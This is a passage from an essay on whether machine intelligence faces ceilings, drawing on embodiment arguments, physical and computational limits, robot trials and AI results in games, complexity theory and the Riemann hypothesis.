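Bennett's alternative starts from enactivism, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable. On this view, someone who works out a sum on paper is thinking partly with the paper. Bennett therefore describes the environment as a set of possible states, without an agent that looks at it from outside. A fact is the set of states in which it is true. Any real system, such as a particular computer, can represent only some facts, and Bennett calls these its vocabulary. A task consists of inputs and the correct ways of completing them, and a policy is a rule that limits how the system completes them.

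Many rules can fit the same experience, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. AIXI favours the simplest, but how simple a rule looks depends on the language it is written in. Bennett prefers the weakest rule that gives correct results, meaning the one that excludes the least.

Suppose a forager has picked berries only by the river, where red ones are good to eat and green ones are not. "Pick a red berry" and "pick a red berry by the river" have both been right every time, but the first rule is weaker and also applies on a hillside. Bennett measures weakness by counting the statements compatible with each rule. If the forager's vocabulary contains five facts that could all be true together, a rule that fixes one of them is compatible with 2^4 = 16 statements, and a rule that fixes two is compatible with 2^3 = 8. If all tasks are equally likely, the weakest correct rule is the most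 likely to work on a new task.

The vocabulary affects how weak a correct rule can be. Bennett measures this by "utility", the number of statements compatible with the weakest correct rule minus the number of correct outputs. Intelligence at a task reaches his upper bound when the vocabulary has the highest utility and the rule is the weakest correct one in that vocabulary. Utility is highest when the vocabulary includes every possible fact about the environment.

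No real system can reach this bound, because anything engineers build has a finite vocabulary, and a very large vocabulary could make the task too hard to compute. Bennett concludes that AGI will be "safer, but more limited" than researchers have supposed.

The bound doesn't establish that much. Like Chollet's definition, it concerns the efficiency of learning and doesn't limit skill. Brains are finite too, and the proof doesn't show how close people are to the bound. Treating all tasks as equally likely is also a choice of weights, although Bennett defends it by arguing that the environment has no preferences among goals. His framework does explain why extra intelligence sometimes brings no benefit. For example, a more intelligent driver would probably not drive much better, and nobody can find meaning in random noise.

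### Slow communication

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that hardware has shaped human intelligence by letting people think far more than they can express. Machines exchange information at gigabits per second, and people at only a few bits per second. Even at 100 bits per second, a person would need almost four months to convey a message that takes a machine one second. Lawrence calls the ratio of computing to communicating an "embodiment factor". It is very high in people and low in computers, which can share results about as fast as they produce them.

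People can communicate very little of what they think, so they have to guess what others are thinking. Lawrence believes that people became intelligent partly through this need to model one another and plan together. He reasons that if emotional intelligence results from limited communication, a machine might be unable to reproduce it without the same limitation. In that case, a machine could never be superintelligent in the usual sense of surpassing people in every ability.

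This plausibly explains how people became good at understanding one another, but the ability could also arise in other ways. Lawrence wrote before today's large language models, which learned from an enormous amount of text by people who were guessing at each other's thoughts. If a narrow channel did turn out to be necessary, engineers could easily add one, since slowing a connection is much simpler than speeding it up. His argument is a reason to expect machine abilities to be uneven, but not to expect a ceiling near the human level, and fast communication between copies is a large advantage on many tasks.

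### The abstraction barrier

If language models get their understanding from human writing, they may also be confined to human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "abstraction barrier" and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. According to the hypothesis, systems that learn mainly from human concepts can recombine them but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They might exceed people only through greater speed and memory.

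The idea comes from Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about consciousness. Lerchner argues that a physical system computes only if somebody divides its continuous processes into a finite set of meaningful states. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) summarises the argument and describes this "mapmaker" as an active agent that depends on its metabolism and could die.

The voltages in a circuit don't by themselves determine what it computes. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means 1, the circuit computes "and", because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because it gives 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

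Despite the emphasis on metabolism, Lerchner doesn't endorse the living-body thesis. His argument "does not rely on biological exclusivity", and he allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. The argument about consciousness also doesn't establish anything about competence. The circuit's outputs are the same whatever someone calls its states, and a machine that controls a reactor keeps controlling it. The abstraction barrier depends on the further claim that only an experiencing agent can derive new concepts from physical reality.

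Genewein and colleagues argue for the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models receive, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models got concepts such as force from people, who had developed them over many centuries by observing the world and testing their ideas. If they are right, high benchmark scores may reflect mastery of what people already know how to express and check, and progress could slow once models have mastered it.

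Hassabis proposed a similar test with a more generous starting point. He asked whether an AI system could arrive at general relativity from the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he answered that it clearly couldn't yet. Genewein and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does.
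- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of concepts, such as an unexpected move in a known game.
- Transformative creativity creates a new set of concepts, as quantum theory did.

They place most AI achievements so far in the first two levels, including the famous move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo in a 2016 game of Go against Lee Sae Dol. AI proofs in mathematics do not settle whether machines can reach the third level, since a proof can be new even if all its concepts are old.

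The thought experiment leaves out the fact that the people who discovered these theories had more than old books. Newton relied on recent astronomical observations, and later physicists had electrical instruments. A person who had read only pre-Newtonian texts and could do no experiments would probably not have discovered general relativity either. The thought experiment therefore supports the interaction thesis much better than the living-body thesis, because it suggests that reading is not enough and that a system needs access to the world to form new concepts.

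Genewein and colleagues offer two counterarguments. First, a machine could learn differently, by interacting with its surroundings and forming concepts directly from sensor data. This might require a new kind of AI system, and the pace of physical experiments would limit how fast it could check its ideas. Second, a single system may not need to pass the barrier. Human organisations achieve things that their members could not achieve alone, and millions of AI systems working together might likewise achieve what no human organisation could, even if each system stopped near the human level.

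The second counterargument would avoid the barrier only for problems that existing concepts can solve, unless groups of systems can form concepts that their members can't. Groups of people have done this, but their members could look at the world for themselves.

### Language models in robot bodies

If a mind can be separated from its body, a system that developed without a body should be able to use one later. Researchers can now test this by connecting language models to robots.

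Anthropic found that a model's success depended heavily on how it was connected to the robot. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot, or had simple tools for finding their direction. This result tests the hardware thesis and is close to what Bennett's formula predicts, because changing f₂ while keeping f₁ the same turned failure into success. But it also shows that engineers can improve the interpreter without changing the mind.

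Anthropic ran those tests before OpenAI released GPT-6, and later models have done much better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests the interaction thesis in simulation. The models controlled a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could then keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

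The results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In a navigation task that required leaving a package undisturbed, every model walked the robot to its destination in every attempt. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine.

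The models could transfer reasoning learned without a body to a body they had hardly used, but they were much worse at handling awkward objects. This pattern fits the view that some competences need more physical experience than others, but not the view that a system without a living body can't act intelligently in physical surroundings.

Real robots are a harder test than simulated ones because friction and soft materials are difficult to simulate. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. New software should not have fixed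 these failures if they were due to the lack of a living body.

General models now compete with systems designed for robots. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the evaluation company Playground ranks language models first and second in its index of robot ability, ahead of every dedicated controller. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks for real robots are unsolved.

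Dedicated systems have improved too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's new vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. It succeeded at closing a toolbox lid 93 per cent of the time, up from 0 for the earlier model. The success rate rose from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and from 0 to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, the Chinese outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

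In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but 凤凰网科技 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose the trial's length or number of attempts. The trial supports the interaction thesis, since the model learned to act from data about acting. It also counts against the living-body thesis for this kind of work, because the robot does a factory job without bodily needs.

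Robots may also need fewer senses than people expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had assumed that robots would need to sense force for tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did these tasks using only vision, after more video demonstrations.

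Those demonstrations give a defender of the living-body thesis a good reply. A person performs the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a model then learns from the recordings. Language models similarly learned from text written by people who had spent their lives lifting, pouring and dropping things. The robot results therefore show that a machine can use skills that began in living bodies, but not that such skills could have arisen without them. To test that, researchers would have to train a robot by its own trial and error, with no human text or demonstrations. The optimisation view doesn't depend on that robot succeeding, though, because engineers have the human data and can build on it.

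## Physics and computation: which limits engineering can remove

A machine that has learned everything it can from human data still has to run on physical hardware and produce results in time for them to be useful. Some limits on human thinking come from nerve cells and skulls, and engineers have already overcome several of these. Other limits apply to anything made of matter or to any method of solving a problem, and engineering cannot remove them.

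### The brain and the computer

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the advantages of digital hardware over the brain, and Legg has made a similar comparison. The table combines their figures with a few standard ones.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | up to about 200 signals a second per nerve cell | about 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Signal speed | 30 to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
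| Power use | about 20 watts | hundreds of megawatts for a large AI data centre |
| Size | a little over a litre, with fewer than 100 billion nerve cells | a warehouse or larger |
| Working memory | four or five items | the text of several books |
| Copying | impossible | exact |

A computer's clock runs ten million times faster than a nerve cell, but that doesn't make the computer think ten million times faster, because the brain's cells all work at once, through hundreds of trillions of connections. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 calculations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about that many and draws up to 700 watts. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, one chip has roughly the raw computing power of one brain and uses up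 to 35 times as much electrical power as the brain uses energy per second.

The brain is therefore more energy-efficient than the chip. Genewein and colleagues add that analogue computing, which works with continuous quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. But efficiency matters more to an animal that has to find food than to a machine connected to a power grid. Running the chip for a day takes about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars.

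Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. Suppose any two parts of a mind must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres a second, a signal travels 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds allowed each way, so a biological brain could be no wider than that. A computer whose signals travelled at the speed of light could be 1,500 kilometres across.

### Better equipment or new abilities?

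Most of these advantages add speed or scale, so a system that has them does more of what it could already do. Sharing experience also adds scale, but Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of another system's experience is not always enough to learn how to make decisions, because watching an action is different from choosing it.

A larger working memory could make new abilities possible. A person who can hold only a few items in mind has to break a large computer program into parts and may never notice a conflict between two distant ones. A system that can consider the whole program at once might notice it immediately. Bostrom's list also includes the ability to edit a digital mind and test the result, which surgeons can't safely do with a brain, and the possibility of giving it specialised machinery for fields such as programming or engineering. People find seeing easy and geometry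 hard partly because evolution gave them such machinery for vision but not for geometry.

Some critics object that these improvements are better equipment and not a different kind of intelligence, just as a crane lifts far more than a person but is still only lifting. On this view, a faster machine with more memory performs the same mental operations as people do, and anything it discovered could be explained to a motivated person with enough time. These critics would not call a result intelligent if nobody could ever understand it.

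This argument depends mostly on the phrase "enough time". A mind that ran a million times faster than a person could do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. If a person needed 500 years to follow its reasoning, they would die before reaching the end, so the explanation would make no practical difference. Many tasks also have deadlines. Someone who needs a week to find a flaw in a computer network can't defend it against a system that finds and uses the flaw in an hour. Enough speed and copying therefore change what a system can do, even if each step is of a familiar kind.

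The objection still has some force against claims about minds of a different quality. Vinge's example of the very fast dog suggests that speed doesn't supply a missing ability. On the optimisation view, however, performance that comes from better equipment counts just as much towards a system's intelligence.

The brain's limits may also have advantages. Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) argue in *Less is More* that shortages of energy, time and memory force the brain to compress what it learns into simple rules, and that this is why infants can learn from so few examples. They illustrate this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves needed, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 20 take more than a million. But the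 rules stay the same, so a person who understands them can solve the puzzle with any number of discs.

This is a good reason to think that adding computing power isn't always the best way to improve a learner. But like Lawrence's argument about slow communication, it doesn't imply a ceiling on machines, because engineers can impose such limits deliberately, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. Their paper also cites language models' lack of formal reasoning, but the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have made that evidence out of date.

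### Limits on anything made of matter

Genewein and colleagues name four physical limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Simple calculations give an idea of how far away they are.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin), T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules per bit erased. At that minimum, a brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. That is 7 million times Carlsmith's 10^15 calculations a second, or 7,000 times if each calculation erases a thousand bits. On the same thousand-bit assumption, the H100 uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. A computer that never erased anything could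 in principle use less than this minimum.

Bremermann's limit, which follows from relativity and quantum mechanics, is that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. A one-kilogram chip that did 10^15 calculations a second, each on a thousand bits, would process 10^18 bits a second, about 10^32 times less than the limit. Nobody knows how to build a machine that comes close to the limit, since it would have to turn all its mass into energy for computing.

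Current technology is much closer to the limit set by the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre already travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Light covers only 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, and it needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres along the Earth's surface to the opposite side. To a mind running a million times faster than a person, that delay would be like a wait of more than 18 hours. A very fast mind would have to be compact, or else its parts would have to work with long waits between messages.

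The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit in a region of a given size and energy. For a sphere of radius R containing energy E, the maximum in bits is:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

An object with the mass and size of a human brain (1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres) could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. That is about 10^28 times the capacity of a 30-terabyte disk drive, which holds 2.4 × 10^14 bits.

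Together these limits rule out infinite speed and infinite memory in any finite machine, and therefore literally unbounded intelligence. If the speed of the one-kilogram chip doubled repeatedly, as in Solomonoff's argument, it would reach Bremermann's limit after about 106 doublings. Heat, the cost of factories and the size of atoms would stop engineers much sooner. But the fundamental limits are far above both brains and present computers, so they give no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

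### When faster hardware barely helps

More computing power helps some tasks more than others. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^n steps for a problem with n parts, and a computer can do 2^50 steps in a day. In that time it can solve a problem with 50 parts. A computer a thousand times faster can do about 2^60 steps, because 2^10 is 1,024, so it can solve a problem with about 60 parts. Another thousandfold speed-up would add only ten more. If the algorithm took n² steps instead, the first speed-up would allow problems about 32 times as large.

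Even the best physically possible hardware makes little difference to an algorithm of this kind. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have processed about 3.5 × 10^92 bits. If it needed only one bit to test each possibility, it could have tried every combination of 307 yes-or-no choices, but not of 308.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives a practical example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). An employee at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but there are far too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

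A problem is "polynomial", and belongs to the class P, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, such as the search for 300 friends. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open. Fortnow firmly believes that the classes differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

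If P equalled NP and someone found a practical algorithm, one of the main computational limits on superintelligence would disappear. Fortnow expects this to break much of today's cryptography but also to help solve hard problems in many fields, including curing diseases. He adds that even if P equals NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use.

Better algorithms have already removed a related limit. 3-SAT, the standard problem in NP, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n. For 100 variables this is more than a billion times faster, but the growth is still exponential, so a computer a thousand times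 faster can handle only about 14 more variables in the same time.

According to the exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published AI proofs that it is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is:

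2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The O notation omits a constant. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 1,000 variables is about 1.05n, which is no better than exhaustive search. For 10^30 variables it is about 0.67n, and for 10^3000 it is about 0.13n. The saving grows without limit, but extremely slowly. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes exhaustive search only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down.

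The result also applies only to 3-SAT and its close relatives. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities. The best algorithm guaranteed to work on every map still takes roughly 2^n steps. For problems of practical size, a thousandfold speed-up therefore still adds about ten to the largest n that a computer can handle.

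The refutation of ETH matters more as a warning about how people identify limits. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Bill Gasarch published a two-year-old draft on why he believed that several problems were hard. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which he noted was "not mathematical evidence". By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had produced an elementary 18-page refutation with extensive help from ChatGPT, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Some supposed limits on computation may only reflect what human researchers have managed to find.

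AI systems have both removed limits and confirmed them. In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. This means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the "permanent" of a table of numbers, a quantity defined much like the determinant that students learn at school. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then rose to 96 after the new proof.

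Aaronson also reports a case where almost no room for improvement remained. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For a network with n links, the best earlier method that used no random choices took only slightly more than n steps. Three researchers found one that takes a fixed multiple of n steps, with the main ideas coming from GPT-6.2 Astra. This was a considerable achievement, since the problem had been open for decades. But any algorithm has to read the network, which takes about n steps, so even a superintelligence could improve on the new method only by a constant factor.

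### Heuristics and approximate answers

Limits such as P versus NP concern the worst case, the hardest example of a given size. People and machines usually face easier ones. In 2006 the mathematician David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. An algorithm that needed 2^85,900 steps could never have finished, but theirs used the structure of that particular problem to rule out huge numbers of routes at once.

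Heuristics are methods that usually work well but come without a guarantee. Genewein and colleagues argue that heuristics explain most progress in AI, because brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, however much computing power it gets. In chess, for example, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines a billion positions can look not quite six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. A thousandfold faster computer adds fewer than two moves. But a program that skips lines of play the opponent would never allow, and uses a good heuristic to choose which moves to examine first, can look almost twelve moves ahead on the original computer. Brute force would need a computer about a billion times faster to do the same.

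Better methods can therefore help far more than better hardware. This weakens the optimisation view in one respect, because buying more chips may add little intelligence, but it also supports the view, because a machine that is good at finding heuristics could make large gains without more chips. Nobody has a general theory of how good heuristics can become.

Another way around a hard problem is to accept an answer that is nearly the best. The Unique Games Conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in October 2026, limits how far this can go. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes the conjecture as saying, roughly, that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even for someone who will settle for a poor approximation. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the main consequence is that, for many optimisation problems, doing even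 slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP.

One such problem is Max Cut, which asks how to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard technique represents each member as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and turns the arrows so that linked members point as far apart as possible. It then slices the space in half at random and groups together the members whose arrows lie on the same side. Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995 that the average result is at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible.

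If the best division of a network cuts 1,000 links, the technique will cut at least 878 on average. Before October 2026, mathematicians had proved only that guaranteeing more than about 941 was NP-hard, so a much better method might have existed. The new result shows that, if P and NP differ, no machine, however intelligent, can guarantee 879 on every such network in polynomial time. According to Aaronson, OpenAI also proved this for Max Cut without relying on the conjecture.

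People have thus had the best possible guarantee for this task since 1995. But the guarantee is for the worst network anyone could construct. A superintelligence might cut 990 links or more on most networks that engineers care about, and the theorem doesn't determine how often it would succeed. Fortnow makes the same point about P and NP, which could be different classes even if neural networks and 3-SAT solvers work well on the cases that matter to people.

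### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes. If errors double at a steady rate, the length of a useful forecast is:

forecast time = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. The forecaster measures today's temperature to within 0.16 degrees and considers a forecast useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees. The error reaches that size after about five doublings, so the forecast lasts about ten days. With instruments a thousand times more precise, it lasts about 30 days, and with instruments a million times more precise, about 50. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would need a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than 5 degrees, which no instrument could achieve.

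Forecasting follows the same arithmetic as an algorithm that takes 2^n steps. Each thousandfold improvement allows ten more doublings, and greater intelligence doesn't change the exponent. It can only help a forecaster get closer to the limit, by using the measurements better or building a more accurate model.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this example because its errors don't all grow at the same rate. Errors in small features, such as the air currents inside a thundercloud, double much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1969 that each improvement in detail might therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added four days, then two, then one and so on, the forecast could never extend beyond eight days, even with almost perfect measurements. Fuqing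 Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the limit for day-to-day weather outside the tropics and polar regions is about two weeks.

Averages are easier to predict than single events. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A machine may also be able to control a system it can't predict. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when released, but engineers can balance it upright by measuring its position many times a second and correcting each small error before it grows. Fast machines are well suited to this kind of control, so a limit on prediction doesn't always limit a machine's power to the same degree.

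### Which feats are possible?

Only a few imagined feats clearly conflict with these limits. A machine could not forecast individual thunderstorms a year ahead or send a message faster than light. Fox argues that no machine could compute what a Turing machine can't, even by using exotic physics such as black holes. Better physics could only make some problems faster to solve, as quantum computers would for factoring large numbers. He is much more doubtful of other claims about what machines will never do. Computer scientists once said that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go.

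The known physical limits don't settle whether most of the feats people hope for or fear are possible. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so no law of physics or chemistry restricts mammals to a human lifespan, but that doesn't show that a treatment could slow ageing in people already alive. To find out, even a superintelligence would probably need experiments on living tissue, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Some tasks also take a long time even for someone who knows exactly what to do. A player who has mastered the Tower of Hanoi would still need about 585 billion years to move 64 discs at one move a second.

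If Carlsmith's estimate is right, a single modern chip could supply enough computing power to match a brain's performance, although a detailed copy of its biology might need far more. Simulating a particular person's brain would also require an accurate record of its hundreds of trillions of connections and their strengths. Whether anyone could make that record depends on how well future instruments can scan brain tissue and how much detail the simulation can leave out. Bremermann's limit and the theory of NP do not help in judging this.

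## Trials of AI systems: how far above human level do results go?

The known laws of physics allow performance far above human level. Trials of AI systems show how far machines have already gone beyond that level, and where their progress has begun to level off. Progress may level off because the test has no harder questions left, or because the task allows nothing better, as in noughts and crosses. It is evidence of a limit on the machine only if the system stops improving while better performance is still possible.

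### Games

*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of each game. It played millions of games against itself and adjusted its neural network to favour moves that led to wins. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a program already much stronger than any person, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839.

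Chess programs, or engines, have since become so strong that two of the best draw nearly every game they begin from the normal position. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore choose openings that favour one side and have the engines play each one twice, swapping colours. Suppose a new engine plays last year's version 100 times from the normal position, winning 2 games and drawing the rest. Its score of 51 per cent equals a lead of 7 points on the standard rating scale, while a 200-point lead means a score of about 76 per cent. A perfect player might do little better, because nobody can force a win from a drawn position against an opponent who makes no losing mistakes.

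Play near a ceiling would look like this. Nobody has proved that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, but Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that it does in draughts. Machines have reached the ceiling in draughts, and could improve only by setting better traps for opponents who make mistakes.

The ceiling on chess skill is well above human level, and handicap games give some idea of how far. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, and gave him an advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo drew three games and won the other. Engines have become much stronger since then.

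Even in a world as simple and closed as Go, a system can be far above people on average and still have a weakness that people can use. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to find mistakes in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its main method was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

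### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics resembles a game in that a computer can check every step. But a game ends, whereas there is always another theorem to prove, so mathematics itself sets no obvious limit on performance.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but irregularly. Riemann connected their pattern to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. He proposed that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some whose positions are easy to work out. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays close to the expected count. One standard estimate predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the estimate's error at that point is less than 550, and it implies a similar limit for every larger number.

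In June 2026, AI still seemed to be below the best mathematicians. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that the top model scored 6 out of 10 on First Proof, a set of problems the models had not seen before. In August, Anthropic described how its model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a new partial result about the zeros.

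On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Because they worked together, the result doesn't show what Claude could do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then moved to another where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

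Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check them. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, spent the next day checking it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

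- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct. Experts in number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reproduced this, and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules with none failing.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement, and not a similar but easier one.
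- Several independent checking programs accept the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false one.

The proof is therefore correct, but nobody yet understands it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". People who count a result as intelligent only if someone can follow it now have a real example to consider. On the optimisation view, the proof counts in full because the goal was to settle the question.

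For this one problem, the result also comes close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to beat a whole research field working for ten years. Number theorists had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, the last 26 with a million-dollar prize on offer. But a human expert guided the search, and Claude had learned from the number theorists' published work. The standard also requires similar success in virtually every domain.

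The June score seemed to put AI below top mathematicians, but it was out of date within six months. A present weakness may therefore not be a lasting limit.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can do the everyday calculations of a research field. It contains 50 problems that physicists supplied from current research, on subjects from fluid flow to gravitation. The answers had not been published, and each is a number or a sequence of numbers that would be hard to guess.

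One problem is to find the Page time of a model of a black hole, which is roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. A solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically, taking care at points where the equations break down. A co-author of the original paper took about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

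Five AI agents attempted the problems without hints, once with web access and once without. They could write and run code.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

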